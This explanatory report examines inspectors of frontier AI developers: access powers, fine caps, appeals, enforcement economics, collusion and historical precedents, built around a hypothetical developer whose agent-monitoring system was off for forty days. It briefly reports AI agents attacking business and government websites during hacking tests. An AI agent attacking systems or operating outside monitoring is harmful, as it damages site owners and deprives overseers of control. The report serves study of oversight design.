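# Powers, Penalty Limits and Appeals for Independent AI Safety Inspectors

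## What an inspector can be authorised to do

An inspector is a person or body authorised to examine an organisation it does not belong to. Governments appoint inspectors for mines, railways, prisons, schools and drinking water, and private firms do related work on company accounts and consumer products. The authority comes from a law or a contract and always has limits. For example, an inspector may be allowed to enter a building but not to question the staff, or to question everyone but not to compel any action afterwards.

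The same issues now arise for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (US legislators usually set the threshold at 10^26 computing operations in training). They became urgent in 2026, when AI agents, programs that take actions on their own, attacked business and government websites during tests of their hacking ability. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) recounts these incidents, the best known of which was the July attack on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The heads of leading AI companies then promised to admit outside evaluators. Such a promise leaves open what evaluators may see, whom they may tell, and what happens to the company if they find problems.

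### From access to a report

This section uses the example of a developer that has told regulators that a monitoring program checks everything its newest model does as an agent. An inspector suspects that the monitor misses some of the traffic. We assume for now that the inspector works for the state, because only then does the whole process from access to penalty exist. The details come from the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission enforces against makers of general-purpose models, and Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which is much older and which judges have had time to interpret.

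Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission gets access to a model by issuing a decision that names the technical means, the conditions and the deadline. It can ask for source code, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), the infrastructure that hosts the model, and any level of access that the company's own employees have. It can also make the company switch off logging, so that nobody there can watch what the inspector looks at. The company can halt the process by refusing, but the Commission can then fine it. Under *Article 101* of the AI Act, the maximum fine for refusing is the same as for breaking the Act's substantive rules.

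Once inside, the inspector needs access to documents, data and people. Section 20 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* lets an inspector enter at any reasonable time (or at any time if the situation looks dangerous), bring a police constable if obstruction seems likely, order the company to leave part of a site undisturbed, take samples, copy records, and require anyone with relevant information to answer questions and sign a declaration that the answers are true. A prosecutor cannot use a compelled answer against the person who gave it, and nobody has to produce a document covered by legal professional privilege, which broadly means confidential dealings with lawyers. A developer that runs its incident reviews through its lawyers may therefore be able to withhold some of them. Inspectors can also damage their own case by obtaining evidence improperly, and *Obtaining evidence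 using section 20 powers*, a guide from the British safety regulator HSE, has a part on the consequences.

Suppose the logs show that for forty days a fifth of the agent sessions ran with the monitor off. This evidence becomes a finding only when someone decides that it shows a breach or a danger. The threshold varies a good deal. A British safety inspector can serve a prohibition notice, an order to stop an activity, based on an opinion that the activity involves a risk of serious personal injury. To impose a fine, the Commission has to find that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and it must first send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply in writing. The imaginary developer might reply that a second monitor covered those sessions. If that is true, the case probably ends there.

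If the claim is false, the finding has to reach somebody who can act on it. The Commission hardly needs this step, since it both orders the evaluation and imposes the fine. Elsewhere, the process can end once the finding is reported. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, which sends the outside auditor's reports to a committee of the company's own board. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the document is voluntary, with no penalties and no federal agency to supervise compliance. The committee might have the monitor repaired immediately, or it might do nothing, and people outside the company might never find out.

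### The sanction and its ceiling

A sanction can be an order or a fine, and orders are faster. Even before it opens formal proceedings, the Commission may issue emergency orders, called interim measures, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and a breach appears likely on a first look, though not yet finally proved. These measures can include keeping a model off the market.

Fines nearly always have a cap, and legislators write caps in three ways. We can compare them by assuming that the imaginary developer has a yearly turnover of €20 billion.

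| Form of cap | Example | Highest fine for forty days without full monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum | €15 million | €15 million |
| Sum per day | €100,000 a day (an invented figure) | €4 million |
| Share of turnover | 3% of worldwide annual turnover | €600 million |

A fixed cap is simple, and it loses force as companies grow: €15 million is less than a thousandth of this developer's turnover. A daily cap suits a breach that is still going on, such as a refusal to hand over records, because the company can stop the meter by complying. It also makes the start and end dates worth fighting over. A turnover cap grows with the company but would mean little for a developer with large models and no sales yet. In Article 101 the drafters combined two of the forms, 3% of turnover or €15 million, *whichever is higher*, so the percentage takes over once turnover passes €500 million. Had they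 written "lower", the ceiling for the imaginary developer would fall from €600 million to €15 million. (The article also mentions periodic penalty payments, without a daily figure.)

The maximum fine is a poor guide to the usual one. The Commission has to weigh the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and whether the fine is proportionate. It may set a fine far below the maximum.

### Appeals

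When a developer appeals, the sanction still applies unless there is a stay, which pauses its effect until the appeal is over. *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, Section 24* provides for both automatic stays and stays granted on request. An appeal against an improvement notice, which tells a company to put something right, suspends the notice automatically. An appeal against a prohibition notice does not, so the activity remains forbidden unless the company asks the tribunal for a suspension and the tribunal grants it. The reason for the distinction seems to be that delay is tolerable when a company has a defect to fix, but much less so when someone could soon get hurt.

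With a suspended sanction, the authority has found an offence and set the penalty, but the offender pays only after breaking a condition or offending again. For example, the developer might receive a €50 million fine that falls due only if the monitor goes off again within two years. A stay, by contrast, delays a penalty while a court decides whether it is right. The Commission has a similar but weaker power to reopen a closed case if the company breaks commitments that the Commission has made binding. The Commission must still win the reopened case, whereas the amount of a suspended fine is already set.

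An appeals provision also has to set how much the court may decide afresh. In a review of legality, the judges ask whether the authority had the power to act, followed the procedure and reasoned defensibly. In a full review, they can re-examine the facts and replace the decision with their own. The choice can decide the case, as it did in the UK Supreme Court's *HM Inspector of Health and Safety v Chevron North Sea Limited* (2018). In April 2013, inspectors on a North Sea installation judged that corrosion had made the stairways and gratings to the helicopter deck unsafe, and one of them served a prohibition notice. Chevron appealed, then took the metalwork ashore and had it tested. All of it passed the British strength standard except one panel, which an inspector had damaged with a fire axe while checking it for corrosion.

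The tribunal decided the case on two bases. It would have upheld the notice in a modified form if it had considered only what the inspector knew or should have known, but it cancelled the notice after taking the later tests into account. The Supreme Court held that the second approach was correct and that the tribunal should use all the evidence about the risk as it stood on the day of the notice, including evidence that came to light afterwards. Lady Black added that this was no criticism of the inspector, who might even feel freer to act knowing that a tribunal could correct a mistake. The notice remained in force until the tribunal cancelled it, so breaching it before then would still have been a crime.

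Full review on the facts is difficult to apply to AI in practice. Steel gratings can go to a laboratory months later in much the same state, but when a developer keeps retraining a model, comparable evidence exists only if someone has saved the right version and the logs. Full review therefore depends on the power to make a company preserve both at the evidence stage.

The EU's Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over fines under the AI Act, which means it can cancel, reduce or *increase* them. A company that appeals therefore risks a larger fine. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169* reproduces text that makes every Commission decision under the Act reviewable but attaches unlimited jurisdiction to penalties. This suggests that the Court would review an order to withhold a model more narrowly.

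If the fine stands, the Commission has five years from the date the decision becomes final to enforce it. That period restarts when the Commission takes steps to collect and pauses while a court has suspended payment. Paying the fine does not turn the monitor back on, so correction needs a separate order, such as a prohibition notice that stays in force until the company has dealt with the danger.

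### Who the inspector works for

Much of the public argument about AI "auditors" runs together people whose authority comes from different places.

The developer hires the auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes auditing at its best as outside experts using deep and secure access to non-public information to check a company's safety claims and test its practices against relevant standards. It also reports that auditors currently get access through individually negotiated contracts, and that the developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. An embedded evaluator, who works inside the company for months with access close to an employee's, is usually a hired auditor too.

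OpenAI's agreements with four assessors in November 2026 show how a contract can restrict what an auditor publishes. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms of one of the four, Apollo Research. Under those terms, assessors cannot publish what they learn in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or they can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that the monitor was off for forty days and the auditor cannot get the logs, the auditor depends on OpenAI to confirm the story, but may report that OpenAI declined to do so. OpenAI says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

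An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private auditor with a government credential. California created the category in September 2026 with a law called SB 813. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes a voluntary framework under a state agency that requires IVOs to have suitable expertise, use credible methods and stay independent of the companies they assess. The state is to certify IVOs by January 2028, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). Such a credential mainly holds the verifier to a standard. It is evidence to the public that the person reading a developer's logs is competent, but it does not by itself oblige the developer to open them.

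A state inspector has powers of compulsion and does not need the company's consent. Working for the government does not by itself confer these powers. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) notes that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models for the federal government through voluntary agreements with developers. A private expert can also hold state authority temporarily. The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, after reviewing their contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous twelve months. The company can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment.

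### The case for strong powers and the case against

The argument for strong powers starts from evaluators' dependence on the companies they assess. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's 2026 auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they tread carefully around the companies "because we want them to let us back in." An evaluator in that position can mislead the public without lying, by leaving an awkward question out of the plan. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) cites Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts and looked away from signs of fraud. Better funding, such as a proposed pool of company and government money to pay evaluators, would help, but it would not create consequences for companies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy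 & Technology says that outside testers need other tools alongside their tests to change what companies do (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

However, people with unchecked power get things wrong. Inspectors make honest mistakes, as on the Chevron installation, and a stopped business loses money and reputation while it waits to be proved right. Officials may also act without any standard. *What Should Be Done*, a Hyperdimensional piece by a former White House staffer, complains that in June 2026 the US administration restricted the release of two companies' models although nobody, including the administration, could say what a developer had to do to gain approval. The piece is opinion, and it accepts that the security fears were legitimate. But a company cannot comply with an unwritten requirement, and a politician could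 use the same vagueness to reward friends.

Giving an inspector employee-level access to model weights adds one more person from whom a spy or competitor might get the weights, so the Commission must assess an expert's security arrangements before appointing the expert. A paper that Bogen co-wrote warns of another risk, "regulatory moats", which are rules that established firms can afford to follow but newcomers cannot. Closeness to a company can also influence auditors, as money can. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that seating auditors among a company's staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture."

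Most of these objections are to unchecked power, and a legislator can add checks at particular steps. The law can require written standards before a finding, confidentiality when inspectors are given access, a hearing before a fine, and full review after it. But a company with good lawyers can use each check to stall. A right to reply takes weeks, an automatic stay can take years, and a privilege claim may keep the decisive document out altogether. How much delay and lost evidence a safeguard causes, and how much error it prevents, are mostly empirical questions.

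### What kinds of evidence bear on it

Economic models can show what a company that weighs costs against gains would do under a given cap or delay, but their results depend on the assumption that companies behave that way. Historical cases cover inspectors with very different powers over long periods, so they help show how an institution decays or gets captured. But many things changed at once in every case, and it is hard to say which of them mattered. Field experiments are better at identifying causes. If researchers assign auditors or inspections at random, a difference in behaviour afterwards very likely comes from the assignment. However, the results are specific to the industry and country of the experiment, so anyone applying them to an AI laboratory has to argue that it is similar enough.

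Statistical studies cover far more companies and years, but inspectors tend to go where they expect trouble, so heavy inspection and bad records appear together regardless of what the inspections achieve. Enforcement files show in detail how enforcement works in practice, but they over-represent disputes that somebody thought worth fighting. The texts of AI laws establish what an inspector may do on paper, and for several of the newest powers there is little other evidence yet. The only direct evidence from frontier developers is the handful of outside inspections in 2026. The companies agreed to those and largely set their terms, so the inspections are better evidence of what a developer will permit than of what an inspector with powers of compulsion would find.

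## What economic theory predicts about capped fines, delay and appeals

Economic theories of enforcement usually start from an offender who weighs gains against costs. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the reprint of an essay from 1968, assumed that people commit an offence if they expect more from it than from spending the same time and resources on something else. If the offence brings in Y, the punishment costs f in money terms and the chance of conviction is p, the offender's expected utility is

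p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

An offender who is neutral about risk treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million as equal to a sure loss of $1 million. For that offender the expression reduces to Y − pf, so deterrence depends on the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. In *Implementing Environmental Regulation*, a survey of this literature, Heyes (2000) gives the matching rule that a company complies if complying costs no more than the expected penalty.

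### What a fine is worth as a deterrent

Becker's p covers everything between the offence and the punishment. For an AI developer it helps to split it into the chance p that an inspector detects the breach and the chance q that the fine survives an appeal. The company also pays late. If it can earn a return of r a year on its money, a fine F due in t years costs it only F / (1 + r)^t today. This gives

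expected penalty = p × q × F / (1 + r)^t

Suppose a developer gains $50 million by skipping a safeguard, p is 0.4, q is 0.7, and the company pays the fine after three years with r at 10%. Multiplying p by q gives 0.28, and dividing by 1.331 to discount for the three years gives a multiplier of about 0.21. A dollar of fine therefore deters about as well as 21 cents paid immediately and with certainty, so the fine must be about $238 million to cancel the $50 million gain. The table applies the same multiplier to a developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion, under three caps modelled on US and European texts.

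| Cap | Highest fine | Expected penalty | Expected penalty with 10% interest during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.3 million |
| $1 million a day, for 90 days | $90 million | $19 million | $25 million |
| 3% of turnover | $600 million | $126 million | $168 million |

Only the turnover cap allows a fine large enough to deter this breach, and only if the authority imposes at least 40% of the maximum. The daily cap would also allow one if the breach lasted about 238 days. The fixed cap is too low by a factor of more than 200. No plausible improvement in detection would make it sufficient, because even a certain and immediate fine of $1 million is a fiftieth of the gain.

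Interest on unpaid fines changes these figures moderately. At interest rate i, the company eventually pays F × (1 + i)^t, so a rate equal to the company's own 10% return cancels the discount and lowers the break-even fine to $179 million. Interest at 4% lowers it to $211 million. Both figures assume that interest runs for the whole delay, which overstates its effect. Interest normally cannot start until the authority has imposed a fine, so the company still benefits from the months of investigation.

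Whether the company must restore the safeguard during the appeal matters more than the discount. If the $50 million is a yearly saving and the company can keep skipping the safeguard during a three-year appeal, the saving is worth about $137 million today. The break-even fine rises to $650 million, which is above the 3% cap. An automatic stay of the order to restore the safeguard can therefore make an otherwise sufficient fine too small to deter the company.

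A cap also affects how bad a breach becomes. Heyes explains that once a company has decided to break a rule, how far it goes depends on how much extra penalty each further step brings. Economists call this marginal deterrence. A company that already expects the maximum fine for switching off one monitor would pay nothing more for switching off a second. The same reasoning applies to whether a company reports its own breach. Heyes describes a model by Livernois and McKenna in which a heavy fine for the original lapse discourages companies from reporting it, so more faults go unrepaired. In that model, it works better to set a lower fine for a reported fault and a much higher one for concealment.

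### Why the best fine may be below the highest possible one

Becker's analysis appears to favour enormous fines, because catching offenders takes police and courts, whereas a fine only transfers money. A government could halve its spending on detection, double the fine, and leave a risk-neutral offender facing the same expected penalty. At the extreme, this reasoning implies almost no inspectors and ruinous fines. Becker himself saw some of the difficulties. Offenders who enjoy risk respond more to a higher chance of conviction than to an equal percentage increase in the punishment, and judges or juries may be unwilling to convict when punishments are very high.

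Andreoni (1991), in *Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines*, argues that a court that convicts only when it has no reasonable doubt will tolerate less doubt as the penalty grows, so conviction becomes less likely. Setting every fine at the maximum may therefore encourage offences, and fines should rise with the severity of the breach. In the worked example, raising the fine from $238 million to $600 million would not strengthen deterrence if it made judges so cautious that q fell from 0.7 to below 0.28. The effect is probably weaker where an authority can impose fines on a lower standard of proof than a criminal court, though judges in any system may scrutinise a $600 million fine more closely than a $1 million one.

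Malik (1990) showed in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* that high fines also make it worth paying to avoid detection. Suppose the developer can spend $20 million to make its records harder to follow, which halves the chance of detection to 0.2. The spending pays for itself whenever the fine is above about $190 million. It also raises the break-even fine from $238 million to $285 million, and produces nothing of value. Heyes reports a related result from his own work on what he calls "uninspectability". Factories can add harmless dummy areas for inspectors to find, or buy land so that remote sensors have to work from further away. In his model, more frequent inspections encourage this spending, while more thorough ones encourage companies to choose equipment that is easier to inspect. If this result applies to AI, an authority would do better with a few thorough examinations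 of logs and weights than with many short visits.

Companies can also spend money on lawyers. According to Heyes, William Reilly, a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said that "four out of every five decisions I make are contested in court". Under the 3% cap in the example, a legal team that lowers q by ten percentage points saves the developer about $18 million in expected penalties. Under the $1 million cap, the same reduction saves $30,000, so hardly anyone would pay for it. Heyes describes a model by Nowell and Shogren in which a higher fine can increase spending on legal challenges so much that illegal dumping rises. In their model, making legal disposal cheaper reliably reduces dumping. The equivalent for AI would be to lower the cost of the safeguard itself, for example through a shared monitoring tool.

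A company also cannot pay more than it has, so raising a fine beyond its assets has no further effect on it. Economists call a company "judgement proof" when its possible liability exceeds its assets, a problem Steven Shavell analysed in 1986. Large companies can deliberately create this problem by putting dangerous work into a subsidiary with few assets, and Heyes cites evidence from Ringleb and Wiggins that US companies did so with environmental risks. Differences in wealth matter even among companies that can pay something. Polinsky and Shavell (1991), in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals*, found that the best fine is generally below the wealth of the richest offenders and may be below the wealth of most offenders. A turnover cap adjusts for wealth only roughly, since a developer can have large sales and larger debts.

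### Getting compliance from a fine that is too small

Many companies comply even though the expected fine is far below the cost of complying. Heyes gives the example of Connecticut, where in an average year the authorities knew of some 800 environmental violations and imposed penalties in 21 cases, averaging $221. The economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation in 1988. In his model, the regulator cannot raise the maximum fine, so it bases inspections on each company's record.

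The version here uses a compliance cost of 10 per period and a maximum fine of 6. Companies start in a normal group, where the chance of inspection is 0.2 and a detected breach brings no fine, only a transfer to a watched group. In the watched group, the chance of inspection is 0.8 and a detected breach brings the fine of 6. A company that passes an inspection there has a 0.5 chance of returning to the normal group. Each company values a cost one period ahead at 95% of the same cost today.

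With an ordinary fine nobody would comply, since even an inspection in every period would threaten a loss of only 6 against a cost of 10. In the watched group the expected fine is lower still, at 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. But compliance there also buys a chance of escape. Let N be the total discounted cost that a company expects from the normal group onwards, and W the cost from the watched group onwards. If the company breaks the rule in the normal group and complies in the watched group, then

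N = 0.95 × (0.8N + 0.2W)

W = 10 + 0.95 × (0.4N + 0.6W)

The 0.4 is the chance of an inspection times the chance of return. Solving the two equations gives N ≈ 61.3 and W ≈ 77.4. A watched company that never complies pays 4.8 every period, which comes to 4.8 / 0.05 = 96, so complying while watched is cheaper at 77.4. In each period, the company spends 5.2 more on complying than its expected fine, but gets a 0.4 chance of a move worth about 15.3, or 6.1 on average.

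In the long run, moves into the watched group have to balance moves out of it. With a 0.2 chance of entering and a 0.4 chance of leaving, a company spends a third of its time there, and that is how often it complies. The regulator never collects a fine. For companies with other compliance costs, the highest cost at which a watched company still complies is

4.8 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.4) / (1 − 0.95 × 0.8) = 12.4

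which is more than twice the maximum fine. (The 0.4 in this expression is the chance of neither entering nor leaving, 1 − 0.2 − 0.4, and only happens to equal the chance of return.) The result is sensitive to forgiveness. If the chance of return after a good inspection is 0.1 instead of 0.5, the threshold drops to 6.3, and the company with a cost of 10 gives up complying. If the chance is 0.9, the threshold rises to 18.5, but companies leave so quickly that they spend only 22% of their time under watch.

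Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 Purdue University undergraduates, who played for money. In the version closest to Harrington's case, complying cost 200, while the expected fine in the watched group was 150. A player who always calculated perfectly would never comply in the normal group and always comply in the watched group. The students complied 11% of the time in the normal group and 63% in the watched group, which clearly shows the effect Harrington predicted, but with a lot of noise. Cason and Gangadharan explain the noise by supposing that people choose the more profitable option more often, but not every time.

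Raymond (1999) makes a more damaging criticism in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*. Harrington assumed that companies are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs, and Raymond argues that the result may fail without those assumptions. AI developers differ greatly, but an AI authority would oversee so few that it might learn a good deal about each one's costs by examining it closely, which a regulator of thousands of factories cannot do.

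Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, offer a rival explanation for the same puzzle. Suppose a company has to follow two rules, each costing 15, and the maximum fine for each breach is 10. If the regulator enforces both rules strictly, the company breaks both and pays 20 in fines. If the regulator ignores one breach in return for compliance with the other rule, the company follows that rule at a cost of 15. The same deal reduces compliance by a company that would have followed both rules anyway. It is also a poor model for safety rules that guard against different dangers, since following one rule does nothing to prevent the danger covered by the other.

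### Suspended sanctions and the ladder of sanctions

A suspended fine puts a company in something like Harrington's watched group, because it pays little for a first breach and much more for a second. The clear advantage over a new fine is that the company may have little left to appeal if it breaks the condition. In the worked example, this moves q towards 1 and t towards 0, so the fine needed to deter a second $50 million breach falls from $238 million to about $125 million.

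In Harrington's model, if the regulator moves a company to the watched group but keeps inspecting it at the normal rate of 0.2, the highest compliance cost at which the company complies falls from 12.4 to 1.7. Most of the leverage comes from closer inspection, so a suspended fine without extra access for inspectors would do very little. Companies in the model leave the watched group only after an inspector finds them in compliance. If a suspension instead expires after two years, a developer that cheated without being noticed leaves it as early as one that kept its monitor running.

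*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, extends the same idea to a series of responses, which they drew as a pyramid. The regulator starts with persuasion. If the company does not respond, the regulator moves up to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the licence and finally revocation. When the company cooperates, the regulator moves back down. Because the regulator could go to the top, Ayres and Braithwaite expected most cases to end near the bottom, where enforcement is cheap and companies keep some goodwill. For a frontier developer, the steps might be a letter about the monitor, a published warning, a fine, a ban on releasing new models, and an order to withdraw the current one.

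A low cap on fines can do harm even if the authority rarely imposes them. If the only steps are a warning, a $1 million fine and a complete shutdown, the company can ignore the warning and the fine and bet that no official will dare to order a shutdown. Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* sets out two conditions under which an approach that both punishes and forgives can work. Companies have to care enough about future dealings with the regulator to give up a short-term gain, and the available sanctions have to suit the ways in which companies can evade the rules.

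Theory does not support escalation in every case. *A Model of Optimal Fines for Repeat Offenders* (Polinsky and Rubinfeld, 1991) uses four sets of assumptions about what people gain from offending. Heavier fines for a second offence may be optimal under one set, lighter fines may be optimal under another, and the fine should stay the same under the other two. Inspectors' mistakes cause a further problem at the highest level of enforcement. Cason and Gangadharan discuss a scheme with a third group that companies can never leave. The scheme greatly reduces violations if inspectors never err, but if they sometimes accuse a compliant company, every company eventually ends up in that group.

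### What appeals add and what they cost

A government can reduce mistakes by inspectors and courts by spending more on getting every first decision right, or by allowing appeals. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) argued that appeals can be cheaper because the parties themselves often know when a decision is wrong. If wrongly punished companies appeal and rightly punished ones don't, the higher court reviews only a few cases, the ones most likely to contain errors. Chevron's appeal over the helicopter deck fits this argument well.

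This sorting works only if an appeal costs more than a guilty company can expect to gain from it. Schwartz's *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* singles out Shavell's result that only legitimate appeals are brought. That result is less likely to hold when fines are large. If an appeal costs $5 million in legal fees, a guilty company with a $238 million fine should appeal whenever its chance of winning is above about 2%. Delay gives it a reason to appeal even with no chance of winning, since keeping $238 million for three more years at a 10% return is worth $59 million if the company owes no interest. Charging interest on unpaid fines therefore matters more than its modest effect on the expected penalty suggests, because it removes the profit from a hopeless appeal.

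Appeals can strengthen deterrence as well as weaken it. A company gains from complying only if doing so makes a fine less likely, and wrongful fines reduce that gain. Suppose that inspectors fine 40% of guilty companies and 5% of compliant ones. Leaving delay aside, compliance then lowers the expected penalty by 35% of the fine. Suppose also that an appeal court cancels four out of five wrongful fines. If it cancels 30% of rightful fines too, compliance lowers the expected penalty by only 27% of the fine. If it cancels just 5% of them, the reduction grows to 37%. With these numbers, appeals improve deterrence when the court cancels fewer than 10% of rightful fines.

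The prospect of an appeal may also change the original decision. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, treats it as a threat to decision-makers who stray too far from what society wants. If they can foresee which decisions a company would appeal, they avoid making them, so the threat works without many actual appeals. But an inspector who knows that a tribunal will correct mistakes might check less carefully. Lady Black remarked in the Chevron case that inspectors might feel freer to act, which is a benign version of this effect. When harm is imminent, deciding quickly and reliably correcting any mistakes on appeal may be better than taking longer to get the decision right.

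Using a simplified model, Shavell (2010) concludes in *On the Design of the Appeals Process* that the law should allow no appeal when the chance of success is very low, an appeal with the court's permission when it is middling, and an appeal as of right when it is high. An AI law could apply this by type of decision. Inspectors' first prohibition notices under a new and vague standard will often be wrong, which favours an appeal as of right. A request for logs that the statute plainly covers will rarely be wrong, so the law could require a company to persuade a judge that it has a case before it can appeal.

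### When the inspector can be bought

The analysis so far assumes that the inspector reports honestly. Jean Tirole's 1986 model of hierarchies drops that assumption. It has three parties: a principal (here the state or the public), a supervisor who may learn something damaging, and an agent who wants it kept quiet. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends the model and distinguishes collusion by its timing. The supervisor and agent can agree after an inspection to misreport what the supervisor found, or the agent can pay the supervisor beforehand not to look. For a hired AI evaluator, the payment could be next year's contract rather than cash.

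*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) found that a heavier punishment makes this problem worse, because it raises the bribe a manager can afford to offer. Once an inspector has the evidence, silence is worth up to $316 million to the developer under the 3% cap in the worked example, and about half a million under the $1 million cap. The principal has to make honesty pay better than silence, by rewarding inspectors who report or penalizing those who hide evidence, and the cost of this grows with the fine. Yet auditors in the model are useful only if the manager's liability is high and the auditors' information is good. Raising the cap without protecting the inspector's independence may therefore achieve less than legislators expect.

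Khalil and Lawarree (2006) found that an auditor whose independence a company can compromise fairly easily may be totally useless, even with very stiff sanctions on fraud. *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (1996) considers the case where some auditors are honest and the principal cannot tell which. To prevent collusion, the principal has to reward all of them for refusing bribes, so it may be cheaper to tolerate some dishonest reports. That conclusion is sensible when a dishonest report costs shareholders some money, but much harder to accept when the report is about a dangerous model.

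### Catastrophic harm and racing companies

Several assumptions behind these results fail when a breach could cause a catastrophe. One is that the offender can pay for the harm. Suppose a safeguard costing $50 million would prevent a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that does $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, so the safeguard is worth having. But a company worth $40 billion can lose at most $40 billion, so its own expected loss is $40 million, and it would skip the safeguard even if liability for accidents were perfectly enforced. A penalty for the missing safeguard, imposed before any accident, is more likely to work, because the company can pay a penalty large enough to outweigh the $50 million it would save.

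The assumption that breaches can be repeated also fails. In Harrington's model, companies break the rule two-thirds of the time, and the regulator waits for a breach before it watches them closely. That may be tolerable for moderate pollution, but not if a single breach can do irreversible harm. Becker's framework does allow for strict prohibition, since the best number of offences is zero if every offence does more harm than the offender gains and enforcement costs nothing. But inspections cost money, so authorities have to decide where to concentrate them. Rasmusen (1995) showed that the best penalty, and the care that courts should take, can jump at some level of harm instead of rising smoothly. This gives some support to a separate and much stricter set of rules for the most dangerous breaches.

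Emergency orders avoid many of the weaknesses of fines because they take effect at once and do not depend on what the company can pay later. A developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion would lose about $385 million in turnover, though less in profit, from one week without sales. A mistaken order could cause the same loss, which is a strong reason to have a court that can hear an appeal within days while the order stays in force.

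Competition undermines the assumption that the company's gain is fixed. Suppose that the first developer to release a certain kind of model wins business worth $2 billion, and that skipping the safeguard raises a company's chance of being first by ten percentage points. The gain from skipping then rises from $50 million to $250 million, and the break-even fine rises from $238 million to nearly $1.2 billion, twice the 3% cap. If every developer reasons this way, they all skip the safeguard and none gains an advantage.

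A race also makes companies care less about the future, which weakens both Harrington's scheme and the ladder of sanctions. In the numerical example, the watched company stops complying once it values the next period at less than about 86% of the present one. A developer that expects the market to be settled within a year may well discount that steeply, and by the time a three-year appeal ends, the model in question will probably be obsolete. Inspectors can ease the pressure of the race by enforcing the rule against all the leading developers at the same time. A company that complies then loses less ground to its rivals, so a smaller fine is enough to deter violations. A national authority can do this only for the developers within its reach, so the pressure from foreign rivals remains.

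## What the historical record shows, from Athenian auditors to factory inspectors

Governments used inspectors long before economists modelled them and gave them very different combinations of powers. The table compares six arrangements by what the inspector could examine and impose, who received the findings, and who could overturn the result.

| Inspector | Could examine | Could impose | Reported to | Who could undo the result |
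|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athenian auditors, 4th century BC | Accounts of everyone leaving public office | Nothing | A citizen jury | Nobody, once the jury had voted |
| Roman censors | Citizens' property and conduct | Loss of rank | Nobody | The other censor, or later censors |
| Investigating censors in Ming China | Officials, courts, prisons, granaries | Decisions in small matters | The emperor | The emperor |
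| Spanish residencia judges | An official's whole term in office | Fines, bans from office | The Council of the Indies | The Council, on appeal |
| British factory inspectors from 1833 | Mills, workers, registers | Binding rules, fines up to £20 | The Home Secretary | No court, except in forgery cases |
| British factory inspectors from 1844 | The same, with stronger powers | Almost nothing directly | The Home Secretary | Magistrates, by acquitting |

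### Athens and Rome

Athenian auditors had no power to punish. In *The Athenian Constitution*, Aristotle describes a board of ten auditors, chosen by lot and helped by ten assistants, who received the accounts of everyone who had held public office. They took the accounts to court, where a jury of ordinary citizens decided whether the official had done wrong. Modern inspectors who can only report have no guarantee that their findings will be heard. An official convicted of embezzlement had to pay ten times the sum he took. By Becker's reasoning, this penalty would deter a risk-neutral official whenever the chance of conviction was above one in ten. For lesser misconduct, the official paid only the amount the jury assessed, but it doubled if he paid late.

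In an earlier chapter, Aristotle explains how citizens could raise matters that the auditors had missed. For three days after the audit, anyone could write his own name, the official's name, the offence and the penalty he thought suitable on a whitened board and hand it to an examiner. If the examiner thought the charge well founded, it could go to a jury.

This openness also invited political attacks. In 346 BC, opponents of the orator Aeschines used the audit of his embassy to Philip of Macedon to accuse him of misconduct. He responded by prosecuting one of them, Timarchus, who lost the right to bring cases. The charge against Aeschines did not reach a jury until 343, when he narrowly won. In 330, he reminded another jury that an official who had not passed his audit could not leave the country, make a will or dedicate his property to a god, restrictions that kept the official and his money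 within the court's reach.

Roman censors acted as inspectors who could punish without a trial. Citizens elected two of them about every five years to count the population and review its conduct. A censor could put a mark against a man's name, with a written reason, and the mark could cost a senator his seat or a knight his horse. As protection against error, the other censor could block the mark, and the next pair could lift it. Cicero relied on this when he defended Cluentius in 66 BC, arguing that Romans had never treated a censor's mark as equal to a court's verdict. He gave the example of Gaius Geta, whom the censors expelled from the Senate and who later became a censor himself.

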